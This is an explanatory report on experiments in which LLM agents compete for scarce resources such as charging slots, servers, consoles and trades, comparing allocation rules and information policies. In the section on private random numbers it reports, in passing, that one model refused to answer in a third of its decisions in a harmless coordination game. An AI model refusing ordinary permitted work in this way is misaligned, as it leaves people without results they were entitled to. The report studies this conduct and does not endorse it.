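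Grouping the agents reduced overload by about 12 percentage points when capacity was 2. There were usually two groups of three and one agent alone, which limited how many agents moved together. A program Johnson added, rather than the agents themselves, created this grouping by tracking each agent's loyalty and moving it to another group when its loyalty was low. Johnson leaves open whether real devices would develop anything similar.

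Johnson also reports that some agents profit from scarcity. At a capacity of 1, agents at level 5 that tended to follow their forecasts won 84% of rounds. But a request could succeed only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so these agents earned most of their points by correctly not making a request, which would still leave a car with an empty battery.

For seven cars and two charging stations, Johnson recommends identical, cheap software. The experiment better supports telling the cars how many slots and competitors there are and having each car randomise independently. If identical software read the same report and always reacted in the same way, all the cars would make the same choice.

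### Larger commercial models

Mori and Johnson tested commercial models in a similar game, with three or four agents and one or two units. Their 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds. This time the prompt included the capacity, the number of participants and recent attendance, usually for the last five to ten rounds. It also included an instruction for each agent to maximise its own score. Most agents received a short personality description, such as cautious or optimistic.

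With four agents and two units, larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). If each agent had requested a unit at random with 50% probability, requests would have exceeded capacity in 31% of rounds. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models coordinate worse, but they warn that the runs also differed in personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, so model size may not be the cause.

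The random benchmark is also demanding because it serves the group, while the models were prompted to pursue their own scores. Suppose all four agents request with the same probability. An agent does better by requesting if at most one of the other three requests, and better by holding back only if all three request. These two events are equally likely when each agent requests with probability 0.65, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it produces overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this result, and only the larger ones did clearly worse than self-interested agents that randomise.

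The 72.5% figure has a further problem. At a capacity of two, an overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so the average agent must have contributed to overload in at least three quarters of 72.5%, or 54%, of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their large-model runs with four agents in a category whose members contributed in only 20.6% of rounds on average. If the 72.5% comes from these runs, the two results are incompatible.

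Instructions had a larger effect than model size. In runs where three agents with the same personality competed for one unit, cautious agents exceeded capacity in 25% of rounds, about the same as the 26% expected if each agent requested the unit at random with probability C/N. Agents told to be contrarian exceeded capacity in 70% of rounds, agents told that patterns repeat in 81%, and optimists in 89%. These runs used only the larger models.

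Yet the agents' decisions were hardly correlated from round to round. Mori and Johnson's diversity scores correspond to typical correlations of only about 0.06 to 0.14 between two agents. The optimists crowded because each requested the unit in almost every round. If three independent agents each request a single available unit in 80% of rounds, demand exceeds supply in 90% of rounds. A market designer therefore has to measure the average request rate as well as the correlation, because agents with barely correlated decisions can still exceed capacity if each requests the good often.

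Caution also hurt some agents. About a quarter of the 154 agents across all runs made requests in only 20% of rounds on average. Their longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them never got one in 100 rounds. An operator that monitored only overloads would have missed these long waits.

Letting agents talk to one another may help somewhat. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 LLM agents that could exchange messages formed social groups. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, attendance settled slightly above the level at which the bar became crowded.

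### When asking for more always pays

In the El Farol problem, an agent that expects a crowd does better by staying away. Under other rules, an agent gains by asking for the good even when it knows that everyone else will ask too. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such a case with five agents that produced images, text, video, code and speech on one server. The server could provide 20 teraflops of computing power, and each agent could request between 2 and 8.

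If the requests totalled 20 or less, each agent received what it had requested. If they totalled more than 20, the server multiplied each request by (20/total)². When all five agents requested 4, each received 4. If one agent raised its request to 8, the total became 24, so that agent received 8 × (20/24)² = 5.6 and the others fell to 2.8. If all five requested 8, each received only 2, and half of the server's capacity was lost.

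Under this rule, an agent never gets less computing power by requesting more, whatever the others request. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for all five agents to request 8. This can happen even if every agent forecasts correctly, and using different models would not change the incentive.

The researchers tested three versions of the prompt. One put the quality of the agent's own work first, another put avoiding overload first, and the third stated both goals without ranking them. The second and third led to less overload than the first, but none eliminated it, even though the agents received a report on allocations and losses after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to others to cut back. The experiment lasted only five rounds, with three repetitions, so it doesn't show whether agents would eventually learn to share. It does suggest that operators shouldn't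 rely on a prompt to offset a rule that rewards excessive requests.

### Conditions that make crowding worse

Scarcity depends on how many agents are likely to make a request at once, so a large population is harmless if few agents are interested at any one time. Small supplies are more vulnerable, even when agents act independently, because random differences in demand largely cancel out only when the supply is large. The seven cars left 23% of their two charging slots unused on average, while the 300 independent shoppers left only about 3% of the consoles unsold.

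Agents that choose at the same time can't adjust to one another's choices. If the seven cars chose one after another and could see how many slots were left, the third car to try for one would go elsewhere or wait. Software agents can lose this chance to adjust even where customers once arrived gradually, because hundreds of them may place orders before the shop updates its stock display.

Information about availability can make matters worse if it is out of date and everyone receives it at once. Suppose the station reports how busy it was in the previous round, and all seven cars go if it was empty and stay away if it was full. The station then alternates between seven cars and none, so on average it uses one of its two slots, even though every report was accurate when it was made. Delay can also leave supply idle for longer, as in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence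 of increased capacity* (2026), where reports were two rounds old.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested how much agents should see of one another's past choices. Ten identical agents, all running on the small model Qwen2.5 7B, played an El Farol game for 20 rounds. Each agent that went to the bar scored 10 if at most six went and −2 if more did, while each that stayed at home scored 1. All agents learned the previous round's total attendance, and the researchers varied how many other agents' individual choices each could see.

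The group's total score, with later rounds counting for less, was 192 when agents saw no individual choices and 125 when they saw everyone's. Both are far below the 821 the group would have scored if exactly six agents had gone to the bar every time. If everyone had always stayed at home, the score would have been 128, slightly more than the agents achieved when they saw everyone's choices.

The agents tended to avoid what they had seen others do. That is sensible for one agent, but when all of them react against the same record, they are likely to overshoot together. The result comes from a single small model, and the prompt said that going was usually the better choice. Ilami and Heydari also chose the payoffs so that attendance would swing. In three other games, agents gained from agreeing or from sharing discoveries, and more information either improved results or did not clearly change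 them. The experiment therefore does not support a general case against publishing information.

When agents can retry easily, a shortage of goods turns into a shortage of capacity to process requests. If the 200 shopping agents that failed to get a console each retry once a second for a minute, the shop receives 12,000 requests for a product it no longer has. These requests can slow the site for customers who want something else. Retries can also use up the scarce resource itself. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where AI agents decided how to run many models on a limited set of graphics processors, failed launches kept their memory until an agent explicitly released it, so each new attempt could make the shortage worse.

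The last condition is a price that doesn't respond to demand. If the console costs $500 however many people order it, nothing encourages buyers who would be nearly as happy with the rival product to switch. A rising price would normally persuade them one by one, but only if their agents have different price limits. If all 300 agents refuse to pay more than $500, a price of $501 leaves the shop with no orders. Unless owners set the limits themselves, agents that share a model may well arrive at similar ones, so demand in a market with low diversity may swing widely when prices change slightly.

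### Tickets, product releases, charging slots and computing time

Real scarce goods combine these conditions in different ways:

| Good | When agents choose | Cost of a failed request | What happens to unused supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert tickets | Together, when the sale opens | Almost none | Worthless after the concert |
| Limited product release | Together, when the sale opens | Almost none | The shop can sell it later |
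| Charging slots | Throughout the day, with busy hours | A detour or a wait | Each empty hour is lost |
| Computing time | At any time, often automatically | Little, unless the provider charges for it | Each idle hour is lost |

Popular tickets and limited releases meet nearly all of the conditions, because sellers often announce a fixed price and an exact starting time. These sales can be judged better by who got the goods, how many buyers missed out on an acceptable alternative while they were trying, and whether the site kept working. The frequency of overload is a poor measure, because such goods would sell out anyway.

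Wasted supply matters more for charging slots and computing time. A charging station that is overcrowded at six and empty at seven can't sell the empty hour later. A failed request is also worse for a driver than for a shopper, since a driver who finds the station full has already made the journey, though the wasted journey also gives drivers a reason to stop trying. A program that requests computing time can try again with almost no effort, so an operator may have to limit retries even if the original requests were reasonable.

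The crowding experiments described here all used simulated games. None involved AI agents competing for real tickets, consoles or charging slots, and Johnson names tests with physical devices as a next step.

Purchasing bots, programs that buy tickets or limited releases the moment they go on sale, are much older than LLM agents. The United States restricted their use for event tickets in 2016 with the Better Online Ticket Sales Act. Experience with these bots is relevant to simultaneous requests and easy retries, which cause the same technical problems whatever software sends them. It is less relevant to the choice of product, because a purchasing bot's owner has usually decided beforehand what to buy, often to resell it, and expects competition. In the console example, the agents created the rush by all choosing the same product.

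## Spreading demand across limited supply

A market's operator decides how to admit requests, what agents can see and when they see it, all of which can make crowding worse. A simulated experiment with two servers shows that supply can go unused even when agents have accurate information.

### Two servers and a late report

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari of the University of Tokyo gave 16 LLM agents one computing job each and four rounds to finish it. In each round, an agent could send its job to a large server, send it to a small one or wait. The small server could complete two jobs per round. The large one was down for the first two rounds and could complete six per round after that. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which jobs ran, and agents that lost could try again in the next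 round. The researchers told each agent to finish its own job, and no agent could see what the others were choosing.

All the agents read the same status report, which was two rounds old, so it still showed the large server as down in the last two rounds. An agent had to try the server to find out that it was working. In one test that gave no hint the server might recover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,152 decisions and never chose it. A 69-word description of how the server could recover cut the share of missed deadlines by 29 percentage points with Luna and 36 with Haiku, compared with a reminder of similar length that contained nothing new.

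The researchers then tested what happens once an agent has discovered the recovery. One agent had just succeeded at the large server, and in the final round all nine agents with unfinished jobs saw a record of that success. When Haiku agents also had the recovery description, all nine chose the large server in each of the 24 groups. They were right that it was working, but it could take only six of the nine jobs, and the small server stood idle.

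### Nine jobs and eight places

If m agents choose the large server and the other 9 − m choose the small one, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)

With m = 9, this is 6 + 0 = 6. With m = 7 or m = 6, it is 6 + 2 = 8, so an operator that assigns the jobs can complete eight every time. At least one job has to miss its deadline however the jobs are assigned.

Agents that can't communicate can still do better than six by randomising. Suppose each chooses the large server with probability p, independently of the others. The best value of p is about 0.74, which gives these results:

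| Agents choosing the large server | Probability | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.7% | 6 |
| 8 | 21.2% | 7 |
| 6 or 7 | 53.8% | 8 |
| 5 | 12.7% | 7 |
| 4 or fewer | 5.6% | 6 or fewer |

The average is 7.40 jobs, which matches the researchers' own figure.

When everyone chooses the large server, each agent succeeds with probability 6/9, or 67%. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched to the small server alone would be certain to succeed. A split of seven and two is an equilibrium. Each of the seven succeeds with probability 86% and would have only a 67% chance at the small server. But nine identical agents have no basis for choosing which two of them should switch. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a proof that identical agents deciding separately, without any random input, can't reach the best joint outcome in games where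 they have to choose differently. LLM agents have some randomness because a model samples its answers, but sampling makes little difference when the model gives one answer a probability close to 100%.

Self-interest is only a small part of the problem. If each agent cared only about its own job, knew both capacities and knew that nine jobs remained, in equilibrium each would choose the large server with probability 0.81. They would complete 7.29 jobs on average, only slightly fewer than under the best independent randomisation.

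### Giving agents different numbers

The researchers repeated the final round with five models, using 24 groups per condition. In one condition, each agent's prompt also contained its own random number between 0 and 1, with no explanation of what it was for. The table gives the average number of completed jobs:

| Model | No record | Record shared | Record and private numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
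| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

With the shared record alone, no model reached 7.40. Four mostly chose the large server, while Gemini sent about two thirds of its requests to the small one. Adding private numbers raised completions by 1.38 jobs with Sol and 2.54 with Gemini, but Luna and Haiku still chose the large server almost unanimously. Opus refused to answer in a third of its decisions when the number was present. Each refusal counted as waiting, so Opus's result is hard to interpret.

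A further test gave the nine members of each group either one common number or nine different ones, using the same 24 numbers in both cases, to see whether the numbers had to differ between agents. Sol completed 5.12 jobs with common numbers and 7.25 with different ones, and Gemini completed 5.50 and 7.25. Yet Sol's agents chose the large server almost equally often in both cases, in 160 and 158 of 216 decisions. With a common number, members of the same group tended to choose the same server. Seventeen of Sol's 24 groups sent every job to the large server, and the other seven sent most of their jobs to the small one and completed only two to four. Different numbers raised Luna's completions from 6.00 to 6.17, which could be chance, and left Haiku's at 6.00. The test did not include Opus.

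Sol seems to have applied a rough threshold. It never chose the small server when its number was below 0.7, but did so in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was higher. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reported thresholds in an earlier experiment, where groups of four agents had to get as close as possible to one third of their members participating. With private random numbers, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as agents that each participate independently with probability 1/3. When all four agents saw the same identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices.

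Agents can also behave alike when their identifiers differ. Many systems issue identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so identifiers created at about the same time start with the same digits. The two models appeared to treat an identifier as a fraction of the largest possible value. For identifiers created in September 2026, this fraction is about 1/157, well below one third, and over 90% of agents participated. Instructions to choose randomly and independently helped only partly. When agents shared an identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on order numbers or account numbers to make agents act differently. Generating a fresh random number for each agent in ordinary software is safer.

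Telling agents what the number is for also helps. In the server experiment, a rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to the small server and everyone else to the large one. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, and Luna completed 7.42. An incomplete rule, which let agents with higher numbers choose, was less reliable. It raised Luna's completions in one test but lowered them from 6.25 to 5.25 in another, because many of the agents who could choose also went to the small server.

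Even if every agent follows the rule, there may not be exactly eight completions, because the number of agents that draw below 0.22 varies. Repeated rounds can remove this error. In *Achieving perfect coordination amongst agents in the co-action minority game* (2018), agents choose between two restaurants every day. They first choose at random, then some switch at random until the attendance record shows the two groups differ by only one. A one-off sale doesn't leave time for this, but charging stations with regular users might.

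Crowding does no harm if the favoured supply can serve everyone in time. When only six jobs remained, or when agents had a second round, Haiku's unanimous choice wasted no useful capacity. The experiment covered only one kind of recovery, and behaviour varied between runs of the same test. Without the record, for example, Luna sent between 27% and 52% of requests to the large server. An operator would have to test how private numbers affect the models its customers use.

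### Six allocation rules compared

Private numbers can direct agents to supply that would otherwise stand idle, but they don't settle who should get a good that nearly everyone wants. Suppose again that 300 buyers want one of 100 new consoles at $500, but that they can now pay more if necessary. A rival console also costs $500 and is in good supply. For 100 enthusiasts the new console is worth $200 more than the rival, and for the other 200 buyers it is worth $20 more. Everyone who misses out buys the rival. If each agent knows what its owner wants, the rules have these effects, compared with everyone buying the rival:

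| Rule | Enthusiasts who get the new console | Total benefit | Part that buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | about 33 | $8,000 | $8,000, less any spending on speed |
| Lottery | about 33 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Queue in random order | about 33 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Price that rises to $530 | 100 | $20,000 | $17,000 |
| Sealed bids | 100 | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Central matching by rankings | about 33 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

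The first row assumes that enthusiasts' agents are no faster than others.

First come, first served is easy to run, familiar and immediate, and it works well when buyers arrive gradually. With correlated agents it adds to the rush, because each agent has a reason to order in the first second. The consoles go to the agents with the fastest connections and the most persistent retries. An owner can gain by renting a faster server or sending the same order from ten accounts. If every owner uses ten accounts, the shop still sells 100 consoles but has to process ten times as many requests.

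A lottery removes the advantage of speed. The shop might collect requests for an hour and then draw the winners, so it no longer matters if everyone asks at once. But a lottery rations demand without spreading it. The servers in the experiment already chose among requests by lottery, and the small server still stood idle. A lottery also gives indifferent buyers the same chance as enthusiasts.

Duplicate identities are the main way to exploit a lottery. A buyer with one entry has a 33% chance of winning a console. If the buyer secretly enters ten times and everyone else enters once, the chance of winning at least one rises to 98%. The shop therefore has to tie each entry to something that is hard to copy, such as a verified identity. Any limit on entries should apply to the owner, since one person can run many agents.

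Reservations spread demand over time, which suits charging stations. If charging takes an hour, seven cars can share two chargers over four hours. But identical agents may all ask for six o'clock, so the system should offer each car a particular slot instead of showing everyone the same list. Drivers who don't turn up leave slots empty, and someone with an urgent need may have to wait. An agent can also book several slots and cancel all but one at the last minute. A limit of one open booking per car and a fee for late cancellation discourage this. The rush may move to the moment when booking opens, unless the operator orders the queue at random.

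Unlike these rules, a price that rises with demand can separate enthusiasts from other buyers. At $530, the 200 ordinary buyers prefer the rival console. This works only if agents have different price limits and the price keeps up with demand. If the shop updates the price once a minute, hundreds of agents may order at the old price. People with little money lose out even if they want the console badly. Agents can push the price up for others by placing orders and then cancelling them. If the price falls when demand is weak, they can also delay buying, and copies of one model might do so together without any agreement. Duplicate identities bring little advantage, because every buyer pays the current price.

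With sealed bids, the shop collects offers over a period, and the 100 highest bidders win. In this example, each winner pays the highest losing bid, which is $520 because enthusiasts bid $700 and the others bid $520. Speed doesn't matter. A buyer who wants only one console can safely bid its full value, for the same reason as in a second-price auction, and gains nothing from a second identity. A reseller who wants several consoles can sometimes lower the price by bidding less for the later ones, while a dishonest seller can raise it with fake bids. Buyers also have to wait for the result, and wealth matters as much as it does with a rising price. In repeated auctions, bidding algorithms may also learn to keep bids low.

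Sealed bids lose their advantage if agents share a model and don't ask their owners how much they want the console. Suppose all 300 agents assume the average extra value of $80 and bid $580. The shop has to pick the winners by lot, and each pays $580. The total benefit falls to $8,000, and the shop takes all of it. About 67 of the winners are ordinary buyers who pay $80 extra for something worth only $20 extra to them. The shop could reduce this risk by requiring owners to enter their own maximum bid.

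### Central matching

An operator that collects requests and assigns supply can complete eight of the nine computing jobs every time by sending six to the large server and two to the small one while the ninth waits. Ezaki and his co-authors suggest that a coordinating AI could do this and propose comparing it with a simple scheduling program, but they tested neither. If the jobs are interchangeable and the capacities are known, the simple program should be enough.

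When people value goods differently, the operator needs to know what each buyer wants. Under a rule called random serial dictatorship, the operator puts the agents in random order and gives each its favourite among the goods still available. An agent can't gain by misreporting, because its report doesn't affect what is left when its turn comes. In the console example, an agent that misses the new console but listed the rival second gets the rival at once and has no reason to retry. But all 300 agents rank the new console first, so this rule does no better than a lottery at finding the enthusiasts. Asking how strongly each buyer wants it wouldn't help without a price, since every agent could claim to represent an enthusiast. Duplicate identities also give their owner more places in the order.

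*Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) simulates a sale of ten different headphones, one of each, to ten buyers. Buyers report how much they care about six features, such as affordability, battery life and comfort. The paper's matching algorithm finds the weighted combination of features that captures as much as possible of the products' ratings. It then scores each buyer and each product on that combination and pairs them in order of score.

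Aldridge compared this method with others in 100 simulated markets, counting how many of the ten buyers did worse than they could expect from a random draw. The average was 5.0 with random assignment, 1.6 with Aldridge's algorithm and 1.5 with random serial dictatorship. Random serial dictatorship is simpler, did at least as well on this measure and gives buyers no reason to misreport. Buyers can gain by misreporting under Aldridge's algorithm: in one market, a search through 200,000 possible false reports found one that turned a buyer's loss of about 10 points, relative to a random draw, into a gain of 24. The search held the other buyers' reports fixed, which a real agent could not count on.

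The algorithm also did poorly when buyers had similar preferences. In another market, all ten buyers leaned towards highly rated products, but only six of the ten products scored above average, and the algorithm found no way to leave everyone better off than a random draw would. Its check found a way to do so in only 22 of the 100 markets. Agents that share a model may well have similar preferences too. But Aldridge generated the preferences and products artificially and ran no LLM agents, so the simulation illustrates how matching works without showing how real AI shoppers would behave.

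### What to publish, when and to whom

Showing agents recent traffic figures can help or harm. In a version of the server experiment without an outage, Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose the large server, all ten that it rejected moved to the small one, and all eight that were still waiting then returned to the large one. Hiding the figures cut the average wait from 1.25 rounds to 0.83. After an outage, however, the same figures let agents see the first successful request at the recovered server. In one setting, Haiku missed 20% of deadlines with the figures and 74% without them. This suggests that operators should quickly publish whether a service works, but be more careful about publishing how crowded it was.

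Fresher reports solve only part of the problem. When agents had no description of a possible recovery and no record of a success, final-round completions were between 2 and 3.1 with a status report that was two rounds old, and 6 with one that was one round old. With the newer report, Luna and Haiku agents learned that the large server was working, and all of them chose it. In another test, with the large server's capacity cut to three, showing Luna agents a correct record of a success lowered completions from 4.71 to 3.75.

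A shared warning about crowding doesn't reliably help either. Telling Haiku agents that nine of them were competing changed nothing, and with Luna the effect depended on the report's layout. The same team studied drivers' route choices in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026). When AI agents were given a tip about the roads, their choices stayed close to equilibrium. When the researchers added a warning that others might follow the same tip, the agents reacted alike and the congestion persisted.

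The format of shared information can affect whether agents synchronize. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, had agents move around a circle after reading about one another's positions. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms, while Claude agents did the reverse when the incentive to align was stronger. An operator should therefore test a new stock display with several models before using it.

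An operator could also give agents different information. In one setting of the server experiment, Haiku agents always chose the large server when they saw the record of success and never chose it otherwise. Showing the record to only seven of the nine agents should therefore split them seven and two and complete all eight jobs, although nobody has tested this. In a real market, owners could fairly object to an operator that hides useful facts from some of them, and one owner's agents could pool what they see.

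Giving everyone the same facts but a different, randomly drawn time to act is easier to defend. The shop could show live stock and invite 30 buyers every few minutes, instead of opening the sale to all 300 at noon. Agents invited after the consoles sold out could then buy the rival straight away.

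## Testing whether AI traders follow one another

Letting agents act at different times helps a shop, because latecomers can see that the consoles have sold out. In a financial market, however, a trader that acts later may see others buying a share, conclude that they know something good about it, and buy even though its own information is unfavourable. Supervisors have warned that AI agents may herd in this way, but the best-known experiment found that they do so less than people. The warning and the finding can be reconciled, because the experiment measured something narrower than what worries the supervisors.

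### What supervisors mean by herding

The Bank of England is using scenario analysis and simulations to test AI risks, and the tests will focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, published a report on AI, *Financial Stability in Focus*, in 2025. The committee is considering the effects of wider AI use in financial markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, also titled *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026.

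PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* describes the letter in slightly different words. It reports that the Bank is working with foreign counterparts to simulate how trading agents could amplify stress through correlated behaviour or "herding", and seems to treat the two terms as equivalent.

Breeden returned to the subject at a central bankers' forum in June, and in *Agents of change* (2026) she urged central banks to adapt quickly. She said agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" (quoted in FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). This describes a common response rather than herding. She also thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. She proposed no specific rules (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger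 market meltdowns*, 2026).

Two international bodies had raised similar concerns in 2024. According to *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), the International Monetary Fund listed herding among the most cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, was more concerned that firms would adopt similar models. Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, use the term herding more narrowly, for traders that set aside their own information to follow the market, as they had already noted in the first version of their paper (Hansen and Lee, 2025).

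### When a trader should ignore its own information

Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed in 1992 that herding can be rational. They described informational cascades, in which people ignore their own information because other people's earlier choices are stronger evidence.

Suppose a share is worth either $0 or $100, with equal probability, and anyone can buy or sell one share at $50. Traders act one at a time. Each has a private signal, good or bad, that is correct with probability 0.7. Traders see earlier trades but not the signals behind them.

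1. The first trader has a good signal, values the share at 0.7 × $100 = $70, and buys.
2. The second trader infers that the first had a good signal. If its own signal is bad, the two cancel out and the share is worth $50, so it gains nothing by buying or selling. Assume that it follows its own signal in such cases.
3. If the second trader also buys, the third can infer two good signals. Even if its own signal is bad, it puts the probability that the share is worth $100 at (0.7² × 0.3)/(0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.147/0.21 = 0.7. It values the share at $70 and buys.

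Once purchases outnumber sales by two, a cascade starts in which every later trader buys regardless of their own signal, so further purchases reveal nothing. The same happens with selling when sales lead by two. A thousand traders may therefore end up acting on the evidence of two. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the cascade goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.3²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 16%, whereas a thousand pooled signals would almost never be wrong.

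This depends on the price staying at $50. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 that a price that adjusts to trades can remove the effect. Suppose a market maker, a dealer who is always ready to buy and sell, raises the price to reflect the information in each purchase. The first purchase takes it to $70 and the second to $84.48. A third trader with a bad signal still values the share at $70, but now does better by selling. Because the price already reflects the information in earlier trades, each trader acts on its own signal.

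Herding becomes possible again if the market maker learns more slowly than the traders, which can happen when it doesn't know whether there is any news about the share. Suppose it thinks there is a 15% chance of news, and that 95% of traders would then have a signal, while everyone else trades at random. It then treats only about 14% of trades as informed. A trader with a signal knows there is news, so it treats the same purchases as stronger evidence about the share's value.

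| Market | Price after two purchases | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $50.00 | $70.00 | Buy |
| Price adjusts, everyone knows there is news | $84.48 | $70.00 | Sell |
| Price adjusts, market maker doubts there is news | $57.93 | $68.64 | Buy |

### The Federal Reserve experiment

Hansen and Lee had LLMs play this game. They copied a 2009 study by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino so they could compare the models with its 32 participants, who were professionals at financial institutions in London.

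The agents played in groups of eight for eight rounds. In each round, every agent chose what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one. A computer then picked one agent to trade, drew its signal and updated the price. The prompt contained the rules, the current price, all earlier trades and the agent's own previous answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro each played all 32 agents, and the researchers averaged the results across the four models.

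The table shows the share of each type of decision in the two markets with an adjusting price. Hansen and Lee estimated how much of the professionals' behaviour was herding, because the 2009 study did not report it in enough detail.

| Decision | People, news certain | AI, news certain | People, news in doubt | AI, news in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its signal, good or bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
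| Follows one signal, doesn't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Follows the majority whatever its signal | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trades against the majority whatever its signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Same trade whatever its signal, no majority to follow | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Never trades | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Does the opposite of its signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

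The AI agents never herded. With a fixed price, they followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI trading advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

They call it "rational" to follow one's own signal. But when news was in doubt, herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the agents' decisions, and the agents missed all of these opportunities. The agents' explanations suggest why. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was 61.77. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the share was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, using only the 70% accuracy of its signal and ignoring the trades. Including the trades would have given values of 96 and 83, both above the price, so it should have bought with either signal.

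Ignoring other traders also explains most of the difference between the two markets. An agent that does this values the share at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it follows its signal whenever the price is between those values. When news is in doubt, the price moves so slowly that it takes six more purchases than sales to push it above 70. When news is certain, one purchase takes the price to exactly 70, where an agent with a good signal has no reason to trade. A second takes it to 84, where the agent sells regardless of its signal. The 97.4% is weak evidence of good judgement, because an agent that can't learn from others would score about as well.

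The models also differed widely. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 in 37%. Llama 3 rarely made the simple 70-or-30 calculation and gave looser reasons, so the explanation fits the other three models better. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because each model's 256 decisions in a market came from only 32 different rounds, in each of which eight copies answered nearly the same prompt.

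### What brought herding back

Hansen and Lee tried to make the agents herd by changing the prompt. Describing them as people driven partly by greed and fear did not work, and neither did having them play games of 20 rounds. Raising the reward to a million pounds per unit of profit produced herding in only 0.4% of decisions.

Telling the agents when herding was profitable worked much better. In each such round, the prompt included a statement that it was optimal to follow the herd and buy, or sell, regardless of the signal. With this guidance, when news was in doubt, agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, while Nova Pro never did.

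Hansen and Lee present this as a stand-in for the way financial firms would tune their models. It mainly tests whether models follow an instruction, and a real firm would not know when herding was optimal. The profits still matter, because a firm that selects or trains agents by their returns could end up with agents that herd without asking for it. More capable models might also learn from other traders without help. The four models are old by late 2026, and Hansen and Lee warn that the results may not hold for later ones.

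They also simulated how herding would affect prices over 100 rounds. The median gap between price and true value closed faster with the agents that had received the advice than with the ordinary AI agents. But the average gap did not close, because in a few runs the agents herded on wrong signals, and in the worst run the price ended almost 100 away from the true value. The simulation assumed that agents would keep behaving as they had in the short games, but it still illustrates why average or typical accuracy alone is a poor guide for a supervisor, who has to worry about rare bad runs.

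Changing the colours of the signals also affected some models. The original game used white for good and blue for bad. Switching to green for good and red for bad made little difference. When red meant good and green meant bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell to 51% in the market where news was in doubt. Llama 3 began to herd in some rounds. Claude 3.5 did the opposite of its signal in every decision, while Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected.

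### A run on an investment fund

Investors can also rush to sell without seeing one another's trades, simply because they expect others to sell. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, the working paper behind the ECB bulletin, tested this with a fund of 50 investors. Thirty of them had to choose at the same moment whether to redeem, meaning to take their money out. An investor who redeemed received 1. The fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay this, and the investors who stayed bore the loss. If W investors redeemed, each one who stayed received

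(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strong the fund's investments are. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else redeems but only 0.79 when the other 29 do. There are thus two Nash equilibria, one in which all 30 stay and one in which all 30 redeem. Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is always better. Above about 0.77, staying is always better.

Q-learning investors coordinated almost perfectly. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. An investor would follow the same rule if it expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

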